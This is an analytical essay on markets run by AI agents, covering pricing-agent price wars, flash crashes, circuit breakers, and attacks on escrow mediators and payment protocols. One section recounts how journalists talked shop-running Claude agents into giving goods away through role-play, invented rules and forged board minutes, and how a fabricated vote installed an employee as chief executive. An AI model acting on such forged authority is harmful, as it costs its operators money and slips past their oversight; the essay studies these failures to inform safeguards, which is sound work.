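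The firms' daily incentives explain most of the fall in prices. When each consumer compares three of the five firms, the only firm to cut its price is among the three for 60% of consumers, so it sells 18 units. The other four firms share the remaining 12 customers. The table shows the resulting profit for one day before tax, assuming that firms stock exactly what they sell.

| Starting price | Every firm keeps it | One firm cuts by 5 cents: its profit | Each of the other four |
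|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $4.00 | $15.10 | $1.00 |
| $1.50 | $1.00 | $6.10 | −$0.50 |
| $1.10 | −$1.40 | −$1.10 | −$1.70 |
| $0.90 | −$2.60 | −$4.70 | −$2.30 |

A firm gains by cutting its price five cents until the price reaches about $1.08. But a firm with six sales a day needs a price of at least $1.33 to cover its overhead, so the firms head for bankruptcy while still selling above unit cost.

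Karten and colleagues report that firms kept undercutting each other below $1, where another cut no longer improves the day's result. The firms may have been clearing leftover stock, since selling yesterday's unit for 50 cents is better than not selling it. They may also have hoped to outlast their competitors and get all the customers. The researchers don't establish which explanation is right, if either.

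### Three models in the same market

When consumers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini went bankrupt, or 13 of the 15 across three runs. At least one run must have lost all five firms, because losing four in every run would total only 12. In most runs, a single firm survived and raised its price, and the average final price was $3.42. With GPT 5.4, 67% of firms went bankrupt and the final price was $3.69. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firms went bankrupt and the price settled at $1.94, which would leave each firm about $3.60 a day before tax.

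Consumers gained during the price war but paid higher prices afterwards, because no new firms could enter to bring them down.

Karten and colleagues call these failures cascading bankruptcies, though one failure may not cause the next. All five firms suffer from the same low price, and when one leaves, the others have more customers to share. But consumers who compare three firms out of four see more of the market than those who compare three out of five, so each departure also makes undercutting more rewarding. Only a rerun with the first failed firm kept in business would show which effect is stronger.

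The difference between the models is large, but each was run only three times. Winning customers and making money also seem to be separate skills. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as sellers in sealed-bid auctions with hidden customer preferences. The models that won the most customers often did not earn the most. Even the most profitable model earned less than a third of what a seller with perfect hindsight could have made.

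### Why more comparison made things worse

Shoppers who compare more offers normally get a better deal. In The Crash, more comparison led to more bankruptcies, and the way customers divide among five firms that each charge a different price shows why.

| Firm | Consumers see one firm | Consumers see three | Consumers see five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Second | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Third | 6 | 3 | 0 |
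| Fourth | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dearest | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If each consumer sees only one firm, a price cut brings in no extra customers that day. If consumers see all five, a firm that charges one cent more than the cheapest sells nothing.

Karten and colleagues tried to stop the price war with firms they call Stabilizing Firms. They prompted each one to keep its price at or above a minimum that covers unit cost and overhead, not to follow rivals below its target price, and to buy only as much stock as it expects to sell. Each firm also reviews its most successful past days.

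When consumers saw one firm, having three price holders among the five firms cut bankruptcies to 13–20% with all three models. When consumers saw three firms, more than 80% of Gemini's firms still went bankrupt with three price holders, and the rate fell to 7% only when all five were price holders. GPT 5.4's bankruptcy rate rose from 67% with no price holders to above 80% with three. When consumers saw all five firms, more than 65% went bankrupt with every model, even if all five were price holders.

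In this last case, all five firms refuse to sell at a loss, so they can't have a price war, but they can still fail because the prompt doesn't tell them to charge the same price. If one holds its price at $2.00 and the others hold theirs at $2.10, the cheapest gets all 30 customers and the other four sell nothing until their cash runs out. The customer table also suggests why three price holders did so little for GPT. Two ordinary firms that undercut them would take 27 of the 30 customers, leaving three for all the price holders together. Karten and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it follows from their rules.

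### What training changed

The researchers then trained Qwen 3.5 9B to be a better price holder. They ran 27 rounds of training with 32 simulated markets in each, and reduced the number of price holders as results improved. The share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%, and prices settled near $2. Ordinary firms, which had no such training, survived 68% of the time, up from 0%. Karten and colleagues consider this their key result, because the trained firms seem to have protected their rivals by keeping prices from collapsing.

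The 68% comes from training markets that lasted only 32 days. Even a firm that does nothing survives for about 50 days, so this is much easier than surviving a year. The 0% is also hard to interpret, because the training schedule began with five price holders and no ordinary firms whose survival could be measured. By round 15, the schedule had only reached markets with three price holders and two ordinary firms. As in the car buyer's training, the other participants couldn't learn, so no firm discovered how to exploit a rival that won't lower its price.

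### Prices that stay too high, and buyers who pay nothing

Other experiments with pricing agents found the opposite problem. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that language models facing simple undercutting programs soon learned to keep prices well above cost by setting a high price and letting the programs respond to it. When only language models competed, some set-ups led to prices near the monopoly level and others to the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The more competitive set-ups gave agents summaries of past prices and let them see what rivals charged.

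That result agrees with The Crash that more visible prices made high prices harder to sustain, but differs on how far prices fall, so markets run by language models do not generally slide into bankruptcy. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) lists unspoken price collusion and herding by trading agents among the dangers of an automated energy market, based on a scenario rather than an experiment.

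A market can also collapse from too little competition. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) simulates a translation job with several steps, where each agent buys the unfinished work from the agent before it and sells the result to the next. If only one agent can do the last step, no other agent bids against it, so it can offer almost nothing for the draft. The agent that wrote the draft then can't cover its computing costs and stops working, and the agent before it stops too.

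With one agent per step, this chain brought down the whole network in two of the three auction designs. The failures do cascade here, because each agent stops when the next one doesn't pay it. The third design kept going only if the platform paid subsidies, including $0.88 for one step. With four agents per step, all three designs worked.

### How small a push would be enough?

A market that can fail by itself should be easy to attack. Karten and colleagues didn't put a saboteur into The Crash, so what follows is inferred from its rules.

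Suppose five firms charge $2, each has $80, and consumers see all five prices. A saboteur takes over one firm and sells at $1. It gets all 30 customers and breaks even on the goods, so it pays only the overhead and the tax. Its rivals run out of cash on day 22 whether they stay at $2 and sell nothing or match the $1 and sell six units each at no profit. The saboteur needs about $84 to outlast them, $4 more than each of them has.

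If consumers see only three firms, the result depends on how the rivals react. Those that stay at $2 still get three customers each and earn $1 a day before tax, so they survive. Those that match the cut go bankrupt as before. Whether a $1 price bankrupts the rivals could therefore depend on which model runs them. An attacker that could falsify the prices firms see might be able to bankrupt them without selling anything.

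A genuine drop in demand can also push a market toward collapse. If only ten consumers shop each day instead of 30, each of the five firms sells two units and needs a price of $2 to cover its overhead, slightly more than the $1.94 that kept Sonnet's firms in business. Firms would have to notice the change quickly, but in Ahmed and colleagues' auctions, the models that learned fastest before a demand shock were typically the slowest to revise their beliefs after it.

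### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Karten and colleagues compare The Crash to the afternoon in May 2010 when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traces the start of the plunge to a single sell order. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account and adds an analysis of the trading records.

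The order was for E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index and were then worth about $50,000 each. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 of them to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The program would sell 900 contracts if others had traded 10,000, and 4,500 if they had traded 50,000. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even when few of the other traders wanted to keep the contracts they bought.

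| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts to sell |
| 2:45:28 | It has sold about 35,000 contracts; buy orders are below 1% of their level that morning; trading pauses |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 2:51 | The program stops |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier level |

High-frequency traders and other short-term dealers bought at first, but they don't hold large positions for long. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that the two groups' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while the order was for 75,000. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further. An earlier version of the study, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concludes that these traders made the crash worse but didn't trigger it.

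By the end, hardly any buyers were left. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate on behalf of the exchange, said that the sale of only 1,100 contracts pushed the price down 12.75 points in about half a second. The drop triggered an automatic five-second pause, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but no trades took place. An auction then set a new opening price of 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had climbed to 1,097.

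The fund's program kept selling during this rise, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. So the price recovered because buyers came back, not because the seller had stopped. The pause probably helped by giving buyers time to see that the price was out of line. But it happened only once, so nobody can say how the market would have done without it.

The recovery was also incomplete at first. Other securities kept falling after the E-mini began to recover, and between 2:40 and 3:00 investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee* notes that the gap between buying and selling prices in the E-mini soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

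The regulators' staff blamed the flash crash on one firm's abrupt attempt to protect an investment, not on manipulation, according to a New York Times passage quoted by Drum (2010) in *What caused flash crash*. Later allegations that the market was manipulated that day complicate this account, so the crash is not a pure example of a market failing without an attacker.

Its lesson for The Crash is limited in any case, because the E-mini had plenty of potential buyers who had stepped back for a few minutes. In The Crash, firms that leave never return. Those that remain would have to pay overhead during a pause, so stopping trade for a day would bring all of them closer to bankruptcy.

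### When the pause itself causes selling

China tried a much longer halt in January 2016. Under its new rule, trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large stocks moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if the move reached 7%. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) describe how the market fell through both limits on 4 January, the first day of the rule, reaching the second seven minutes after trading resumed. The market fell through both limits again on 7 January. It reached the second one minute after trading resumed, according to the broadcaster DW, and the whole session lasted half an hour, including the halt.

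The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman denied that the halts were the main reason for the slump but admitted that they had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts told the magazine that the two limits were too low and too close together.

Chen and colleagues suggest why a halt can speed up the fall it is supposed to stop. Suppose an investor has $50 of her own, borrows $150 and buys shares for $200. A 25% fall would wipe out her $50. While the market is open, she can sell some shares after a fall of 10%. She can't do that during a halt, so she sells before it starts. Investors who borrow tend to be the optimists, and when they leave, the price depends on the more pessimistic investors who remain. The price then falls towards the level that triggers the halt, which gives others a reason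 to sell as well. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen later tested the theory with E-mini data from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that prices swung more widely and trading increased as the market approached a limit, and that the swings widened faster close to it. The theory predicts this pattern, but bad news can make a market both fall and fluctuate, so the data don't prove that fear of the halt was the cause. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts on the two days in January failed to calm the market and delayed price adjustment.

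The pause that helped in Chicago lasted only five seconds, compared with 15 minutes for the one that did harm in Shanghai, and hardly anyone needs to sell in advance to avoid being stuck for five seconds. The trigger may matter as much as the length. The Chicago pause starts when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price too far because too few buyers are waiting, while Chinese investors could watch the index approach the known level that would trigger a halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a mathematical model that a halt tied to volatility instead of a price level weakens the magnet effect. But members of a US advisory committee thought that five seconds could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

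Markets for AI agents would probably need trading halts that are hard to anticipate. If agents can read the rule that triggers a halt, they can work out when to leave the market before it happens, and many copies of one model may choose the same moment. None of these studies tested this with language models.

### Keeping a crash inside the agent market

If a market of agents crashes, the harm to people depends on how closely the market is connected to the rest of the economy, which Tomašev and colleagues call its permeability. At one extreme, agents pay each other from their users' bank accounts, so a flash crash immediately costs people money. At the other, agents trade in a sealed market, where failures can't hurt anyone outside.

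Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a fully sealed market would be useless, because agents couldn't use it to buy real goods, such as a meal, for their users. They suggest partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents, with human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. An agent's failed trades would then cost its user only the amount already converted. But no single company can decide how separate the whole agent economy is from the ordinary one, because users may leave a platform that requires a separate currency for competitors that accept credit cards.

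A barrier at the exchange could also repeat China's mistake. If the platform stopped conversions whenever withdrawals exceeded 5% of all agent money in a day, then once withdrawals reached 4%, every agent would have a reason to convert its money before conversions stopped. A permanent daily limit on how much each user can convert would be less convenient but would give nobody a reason to rush. This is again an inference, since Tomašev and colleagues propose the currency without testing it.

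Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names, are more sceptical of measures that start only when something has gone wrong. In the mathematical model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, many agents depend on one underlying AI model, so a faulty update can affect all of them without any attacker. Agents may also fail together without a common fault if they follow each other more under stress. Separating groups of agents can limit how far a failure spreads, but it doesn't remove the risk from the model they share.

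Their strongest result concerns actions that nobody can undo. A simple version with invented numbers shows the idea. If irreversible disasters occur at a constant rate of h per year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−hT).

If the collapse rate h is 2% a year, the chance of a collapse over ten years is about 18%. Halving h lowers that chance to 9.5%. Better monitoring and trading halts don't change the result, because neither appears in the formula. Only measures taken beforehand can lower h.

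This conclusion depends on Nagaraj and Lee's stated assumption that no review can intercept the irreversible action in time. That may be true of a payment that becomes final within a second. But if the market holds large payments for an hour, somebody can still cancel them, and monitoring becomes useful again. The flash crash was mostly reversible, at least for the price of the E-mini, whereas a bankruptcy in The Crash is final.

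Nagaraj and Lee call their paper preliminary and their figures illustrative, and they leave fitting the model to real markets to others. They mainly recommend limiting, before problems occur, how many agents depend on any single AI model. The Crash can't show whether that would work for price wars, because Karten and colleagues compared markets run by different models but report no market in which Gemini, GPT and Sonnet competed with each other. In such a market, Sonnet's firms might have steadied the others, or the others might have undercut Sonnet's firms until those went bankrupt too.

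## What if the mediator itself is attacked?

A mediator protects traders only if it is honest, always available and immune to persuasion. Monderer and Tennenholtz's theory assumed a reliable mediator, and the mediators in *CoopEval* and in Ng and Shen's barter market always followed their rules. In a real market, somebody has to build and run the mediator, and an attacker who can't cheat individual traders may attack the mediator instead.

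One successful attack on a mediator can affect many traders at once. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined 669 records of escrowed agent payments, and in 668 of them the money went to the same address, the payment contract of the Agent Commerce Protocol. Every job on that protocol settles through this contract, so a flaw in it could block or misdirect all the payments. Mao and colleagues describe a similar weakness in Virtuals, the platform behind the protocol, where one flaw could have affected every agent launched through the same process.

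### The shop manager and the forged minutes

In one well-documented case, people deceived an AI supervisor at a small snack shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run the shop. In the first phase, employees talked Claudius into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which introduced newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), better tools and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Seymour's approval.

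Like an evaluator in an escrow system, Seymour read text and decided whether to allow payments, though it worked for the shop and so was not a neutral mediator between buyers and sellers.

After Seymour's arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop gave up the full revenue on both. Seymour refused over 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of Seymour. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. When an employee asked to lock in a price for onions to be bought in January, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

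Fixed procedures worked better. In the first phase, Claudius often quoted a low price and an optimistic delivery time straight away. In the second, its prompt required it to check both with its research tools first, so its prices and delivery times increased but became more realistic. Its inventory system also showed what it had paid for each item, and payment links let it collect money before ordering. Anthropic counts the forced procedures among its most effective changes. But it made many overlapping changes and had no unchanged shop for comparison, and employees had also begun to tire of haggling, so the effect of each measure is unknown.

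The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025, republished by To Vima) describes a three-week trial of the same system in the Journal's newsroom. Nearly 70 journalists first dealt with an older version that used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had no supervisor. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, persuaded Claudius over more than 140 messages that it was a 1962 Soviet vending machine, and it announced a day of free goods. A colleague then invented a company rule that required Claudius to stop charging, and it cut all prices to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red.

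After a week, the Journal got the version with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour. For a while, Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Then Long showed it a PDF that presented the shop as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun, along with forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour. After the two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything was free again.

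Seymour may have believed the forgery because it heard about the board from Claudius, which had heard about it from Long. A supervisor that relies on information from the agent it supervises can inherit that agent's mistakes. Another possible cause, suggested by Anthropic and Andon Labs, is that the long conversation filled the context window (the limited amount of text a model can process at once), so Claudius lost track of its goals. Anthropic also said this model had fewer guardrails than the ones it offers customers. The journalists were trying to break the shop for fun, so the trial can't show how often a supervisor would fail in ordinary business.

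### Should a mediator be able to read?

A mediator that only swaps goods can be a simple program, and no forged document can change the result because the program doesn't read documents. But such a program can't judge whether a translation is good. The market needs an evaluator that reads the work to do that, and the seller controls what the evaluator reads.

A deposit can make up for some of the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose a seller offers worthless work for $50 and loses a deposit if the evaluator rejects it. If the evaluator wrongly approves 5% of such work, the seller receives an average of $2.50 per attempt, before counting lost deposits. It loses the deposit 95% of the time, so any deposit above $2.63 makes the attempt unprofitable on average. If the evaluator approved eight out of nine attempts, roughly the rate at which Seymour approved Claudius's requests, the deposit would have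 to exceed $400.

An attacker may not need to persuade the evaluator. Mao and colleagues warn of bribery, secret control by the seller, and attackers who register many evaluators under false names or interfere with job assignments to get their own evaluator chosen. They suggest requiring deposits from evaluators, choosing committees at random, and monitoring for unusual approval rates.

Larger committees help if their members fail independently. If 20% of all evaluators are corrupt, they hold a majority in about 10% of randomly chosen committees of three and 3% of committees of seven. But if all seven members run on the same model, a text that deceives one may also deceive the others.

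Fixed limits can also reduce the damage from a deceived evaluator. Software that rejected any price below cost would have prevented the free-for-all at the Journal, regardless of whether Seymour was deceived about the board. Similarly, an escrow system could require a second check before an evaluator releases more than $100 in a day.

### Who can change the rules?

An attacker that can change a mediator's rules once doesn't have to deceive it in every trade. Claudius nearly lost its supervisor this way during a vote on what to name the new chief executive. One employee, Mihir, had suggested "Big Dawg". Another claimed, without evidence, that their entire part of the company had voted for this name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the claim and announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to give the position back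 to Seymour.

In a market, a group with enough votes could remove the cancel clause, as Ng and Shen's saboteurs were told to try. If each account had a vote, the group could gain votes by opening accounts under false names. The market could limit this risk by letting only verified owners vote and using a program to count the votes.

A mediator run by fixed code is also vulnerable if its owner can replace that code. An attacker who steals the owner's password or cryptographic key can write new rules without winning any vote. A public waiting period before each change gives traders time to withdraw their money, as long as somebody notices the announcement.

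### A correct rule and a false price

A mediator can follow good rules and still pay the wrong person if its information is false. In October 2022, a trader withdrew more than $100 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange run by automated contracts. The exchange let users borrow against their positions, which it valued using prices from other trading venues. The trader used two accounts to take both sides of a large bet on the price of Mango's own token. He then bought the token on those venues until its price had risen many times over. One of his accounts now showed a huge paper profit, and the exchange lent him other users' deposits against it.

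In an example with invented numbers, the first account sells the second 100 million contracts at $0.05 each, and each contract's value follows the token's price. The trader then spends $4 million on tokens, which pushes the price up to $0.55. The second account has gained $50 million on paper, and the first has lost as much. If the exchange lends 80% of a paper profit, the trader can withdraw $40 million and abandon both accounts. When the price falls back, the security for the loan is nearly worthless, and the other users bear the loss.

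The lending rule worked as written, and the price was the actual trading price. The scheme needed no AI agent or break-in. A market of AI agents would face the same danger if its mediator took prices from a venue where a few purchases could move them.

The exchange could have used an average price over a longer period. In the example, suppose the false price lasts half an hour, which is one forty-eighth of a day. The daily average then rises only from $0.05 to about $0.06, and the paper profit falls from $50 million to about $1 million, less than the trader spent on tokens. But an average also responds slowly to real changes. If the token's price collapsed for good, the exchange would overvalue it for hours and lend too much against it.

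Averages are less useful against slow manipulation. Mao and colleagues describe an attack in which somebody shifts a price feed in small, plausible steps until an agent has built up a bad position. They recommend tracking the total drift over days or weeks because checks of single trades can miss it.

### Too many disputes

An attacker can also stop a mediator from working by overloading it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, examines, among other failures, oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

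Suppose an evaluator can settle 100 disputes a day and honest traders file 60. If a saboteur files 80 false ones a day, the backlog grows by 40 a day. After ten days, 400 disputes are waiting, and a new complaint takes about four days to reach the front. That delay might be tolerable for money in escrow, but the spare goods in Ng and Shen's market began to spoil after a single round.

A $5 filing fee would cost the saboteur $400 a day. It would also cost honest traders $300, unless the evaluator refunded those who turned out to be right. The fee works only if the saboteur cares about money or runs out of it.

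Many escrow systems would also need a rule for disputes that nobody settles in time, and that rule can give traders a reason to overload the mediator. If the money goes to the seller after a deadline, dishonest sellers benefit from a long queue. If it returns to the buyer, dishonest buyers can keep finished work without paying. When two traders swap physical goods, returning both units gives neither a profit, but it also stops the trade, which may be a saboteur's only aim.

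### Can traders replace the mediator by talking?

If traders could do the mediator's work by exchanging messages among themselves, an attacker would have no single target. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) studies when players can replace a mediator this way and still withstand both selfish groups and players with unknown aims.

The resulting standard, (k,t)-robustness, roughly requires an equilibrium to tolerate deviations by up to k selfish players acting together and up to t others whose goals are unknown, including saboteurs. No joint deviation by the selfish group may benefit any of its members, even at the expense of the rest. This is stricter than the strong equilibrium that Monderer and Tennenholtz used, which rules out only deviations that benefit every member. The difference matters when one attacker controls several accounts, since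 the attacker may be willing to lose money on one to gain more on another.

Secret sharing lets players combine private information without handing it to a mediator. Suppose two players want to keep the number 7 hidden until both are ready to reveal it. Someone picks a random straight line that equals 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x. One player gets the line's value at x = 1, which is 10, and the other gets its value at x = 2, which is 13. With both values, they can draw the line and read off the 7. In the full method, one share alone reveals nothing about the number. Players can also calculate with such shares, for example to find the winner of an auction without revealing the losing bids.

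A selfish player may wait for the other's share and then keep its own. Abraham and colleagues prevent this by repeating the exchange and hiding the secret among blanks. Each round contains the secret only with probability α, and players can't tell in advance which rounds do. If anyone withholds a share, the others stop. Suppose a player gets 2 points if both learn the secret, 3 if only that player does, and 0 if neither does. Withholding then earns 3α on average, so sharing is at least as good if α is no more than two thirds. A mediator deals the shares in this first version, but the researchers then show how the players can replace it.

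Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, worked out how many players are needed. If n is the total number, including the attackers, talk can always replace the mediator when

n > 3k + 3t.

This holds even if the players don't know each other's goals, and the conversation ends within a fixed number of rounds. When players don't form selfish groups, k is 1. The guarantee then covers a market of 18 with up to four arbitrary attackers, because 3 + 12 = 15 is less than 18. With a fifth attacker, the sum rises to 18 and the guarantee no longer applies.

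By the end of Ng and Shen's experiment, 16 of the 34 agents were attackers. With that many attackers, this guarantee would have required at least 52 agents. It would already have stopped holding when the second group of attackers arrived, bringing the total to eight attackers among 26 agents.

Extra tools lower the number of players required. The table shows the smallest number that meets each condition when k is 1, and its headings give the actual size of Ng and Shen's market.

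| What the players can use | Condition | 4 attackers (22 in market) | 8 attackers (26) | 16 attackers (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | n > 3k + 3t | 16 | 28 | 52 |
| A punishment that hurts everyone, and known goals | n > 2k + 3t | 15 | 27 | 51 |
| Messages that reach everyone identically | n > 2k + 2t | 11 | 19 | 35 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 14 | 26 | 50 |
| Cryptography and a register of certified keys | n > k + t | 6 | 10 | 18 |

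The last three rows guarantee only an approximate result, in which a player may still gain a tiny amount by deviating. Even so, 34 agents with certified keys could cope with 16 attackers. But as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, the players now depend on whoever runs the register instead of on the mediator. If one attacker gets 20 keys from the register, it counts as 20 players, and t may be far higher than anyone thinks. The proofs show only that some mediators can't be replaced when a threshold is missed, so a market that misses one won't necessarily fail.

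The 2006 results also assume that messages arrive in synchronized rounds. Halpern, in a later paper also called *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, considers markets and the internet better described as asynchronous, meaning that messages can arrive late and there is no common clock. A player who is slow to answer then looks the same as one who refuses. In asynchronous systems, the known guarantee requires more than 4k players instead of more than 3k, even with no saboteurs.

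A more basic obstacle is that advice alone doesn't stop a trader from withholding its unit. The mediator in these papers collects messages and sends advice, and the players then act for themselves, while the mediator in the barter market also carries out the trade for those who delegate to it. Talking could help a group agree on a price or choose an evaluator, but something else would have to hold the goods.

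### Checking by peers

A blockchain can hold money without giving control to one company, because many computers run the same contract and check the result. *SYLVA* (Zhao, 2026) combines such a contract with deposits and repeated checks by other agents. The single-author preprint is dated November 2026, and no independent group appears to have confirmed its results.

In Zhao's example, four agents process an invoice in turn. They convert the currency, calculate a tariff, add a reserve for risk and produce a payment voucher. The customer puts money into escrow, and each agent posts a deposit. If the customer rejects the voucher, at least three other agents repeat the disputed steps, using the same input as the accused agent so that it isn't penalized for an earlier agent's mistake. If at least two thirds of them agree on a different output, the accused agent loses part of its deposit to the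 customer. Agents can also decline unfamiliar tasks without a penalty.

Zhao simulated a market of 64 agents in five runs of 1,600 tasks each. By the end, SYLVA completed 82.1% of tasks, compared with 20.6% for a system that assigned agents by a fixed rule. When Zhao changed SYLVA to punish all four agents for every failure, completion fell to 13.7%, because accurate specialists lost work for mistakes they hadn't made. In another test, Zhao added 120 copycat services and 12 fake accounts. The original providers kept 86.2% of revenue under SYLVA and almost nothing in a market that relied on star ratings.

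A smaller test used 6,543 live calls to a DeepSeek model. SYLVA completed 98.3% of tasks, while the fixed assignment completed 45.6%. A single model working alone completed none, but it didn't have the private tariff rules that the specialists had, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of SYLVA's market rules.

These success rates don't measure how well peers judge one another, because in both tests the checking program already had the expected answers. Zhao demonstrated the real peer vote on a blockchain test network with nine registered agents and 19 transactions. In one transaction, three peers took away part of a cheating agent's deposit. Two dishonest peers out of three could do the same to an honest agent, and Zhao's list of five attacks doesn't include this possibility.

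Honest peers can also reach the wrong verdict. Zhao points out that if one specialist has learned of a new tariff and three peers still use the old one, the peers will outvote the specialist, who is right. This is the same problem as the misinformed mediator, except that three agents share the outdated information.

Customers can also withdraw their money from escrow at any time, so a customer could take finished work and leave without paying. Zhao expects providers to refuse that account afterwards, which limits the loss to one small task, but a customer with many accounts could do this repeatedly. For more valuable work, Zhao suggests locking the money for each task.

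SYLVA includes a defence against changes to its rules. The contract's owner must announce new code 24 hours in advance, and participants can withdraw their money during that time even if the contract is paused. The owner can lengthen the notice period but not shorten it, and can eventually give up the power to change the code.

### What payment protocols leave out

Most agent payments have less protection than this. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) divides a purchase into four stages: intent, authorisation, payment and fulfilment. Different companies may handle these stages at different times, so a protocol has to ensure that what the user wanted matches what the agent paid for and what the seller delivered.

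The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, mainly deals with authorisation. It uses signed mandates to record what a user has allowed an agent to buy. According to *Quantifying Trust* (2026), these mandates don't by themselves define escrow, reimbursement or a way to settle disputes. Mao and colleagues, however, credit AP2 with support for escrow. Because the sources differ, a developer can't assume that a system has escrow just because it uses AP2. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) adds that AP2 relies on two other protocols, one for messages between agents and one for access to tools, and weaknesses in either can carry over to AP2.

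Another protocol, x402, attaches a payment to an ordinary web request. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) cites an analysis that found that, under x402's basic payment scheme, a seller could work without being paid, or a buyer could pay and receive nothing. It also cites a survey that found no way to reverse payments in the designs already in use. The paper proposes an escrow with refunds to fill this gap.

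Refunds would not have stopped the Mango Markets scheme, because the false price came from outside the exchange. Mao and colleagues compared eight protocols and interfaces for agent commerce across five security areas, ranging from the agent's own reasoning to legal compliance, and found that none covered all five. Four of the eight, including AP2, are not intended to address market manipulation.

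Who could repair a captured mediator depends on who governs the market. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems shared by several under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single owner can shut down a faulty mediator and restore the old one, as Project Vend's team did with Seymour. Organisations that share a market would first have to agree that the mediator has failed, while traders in an open market may only be able to leave.
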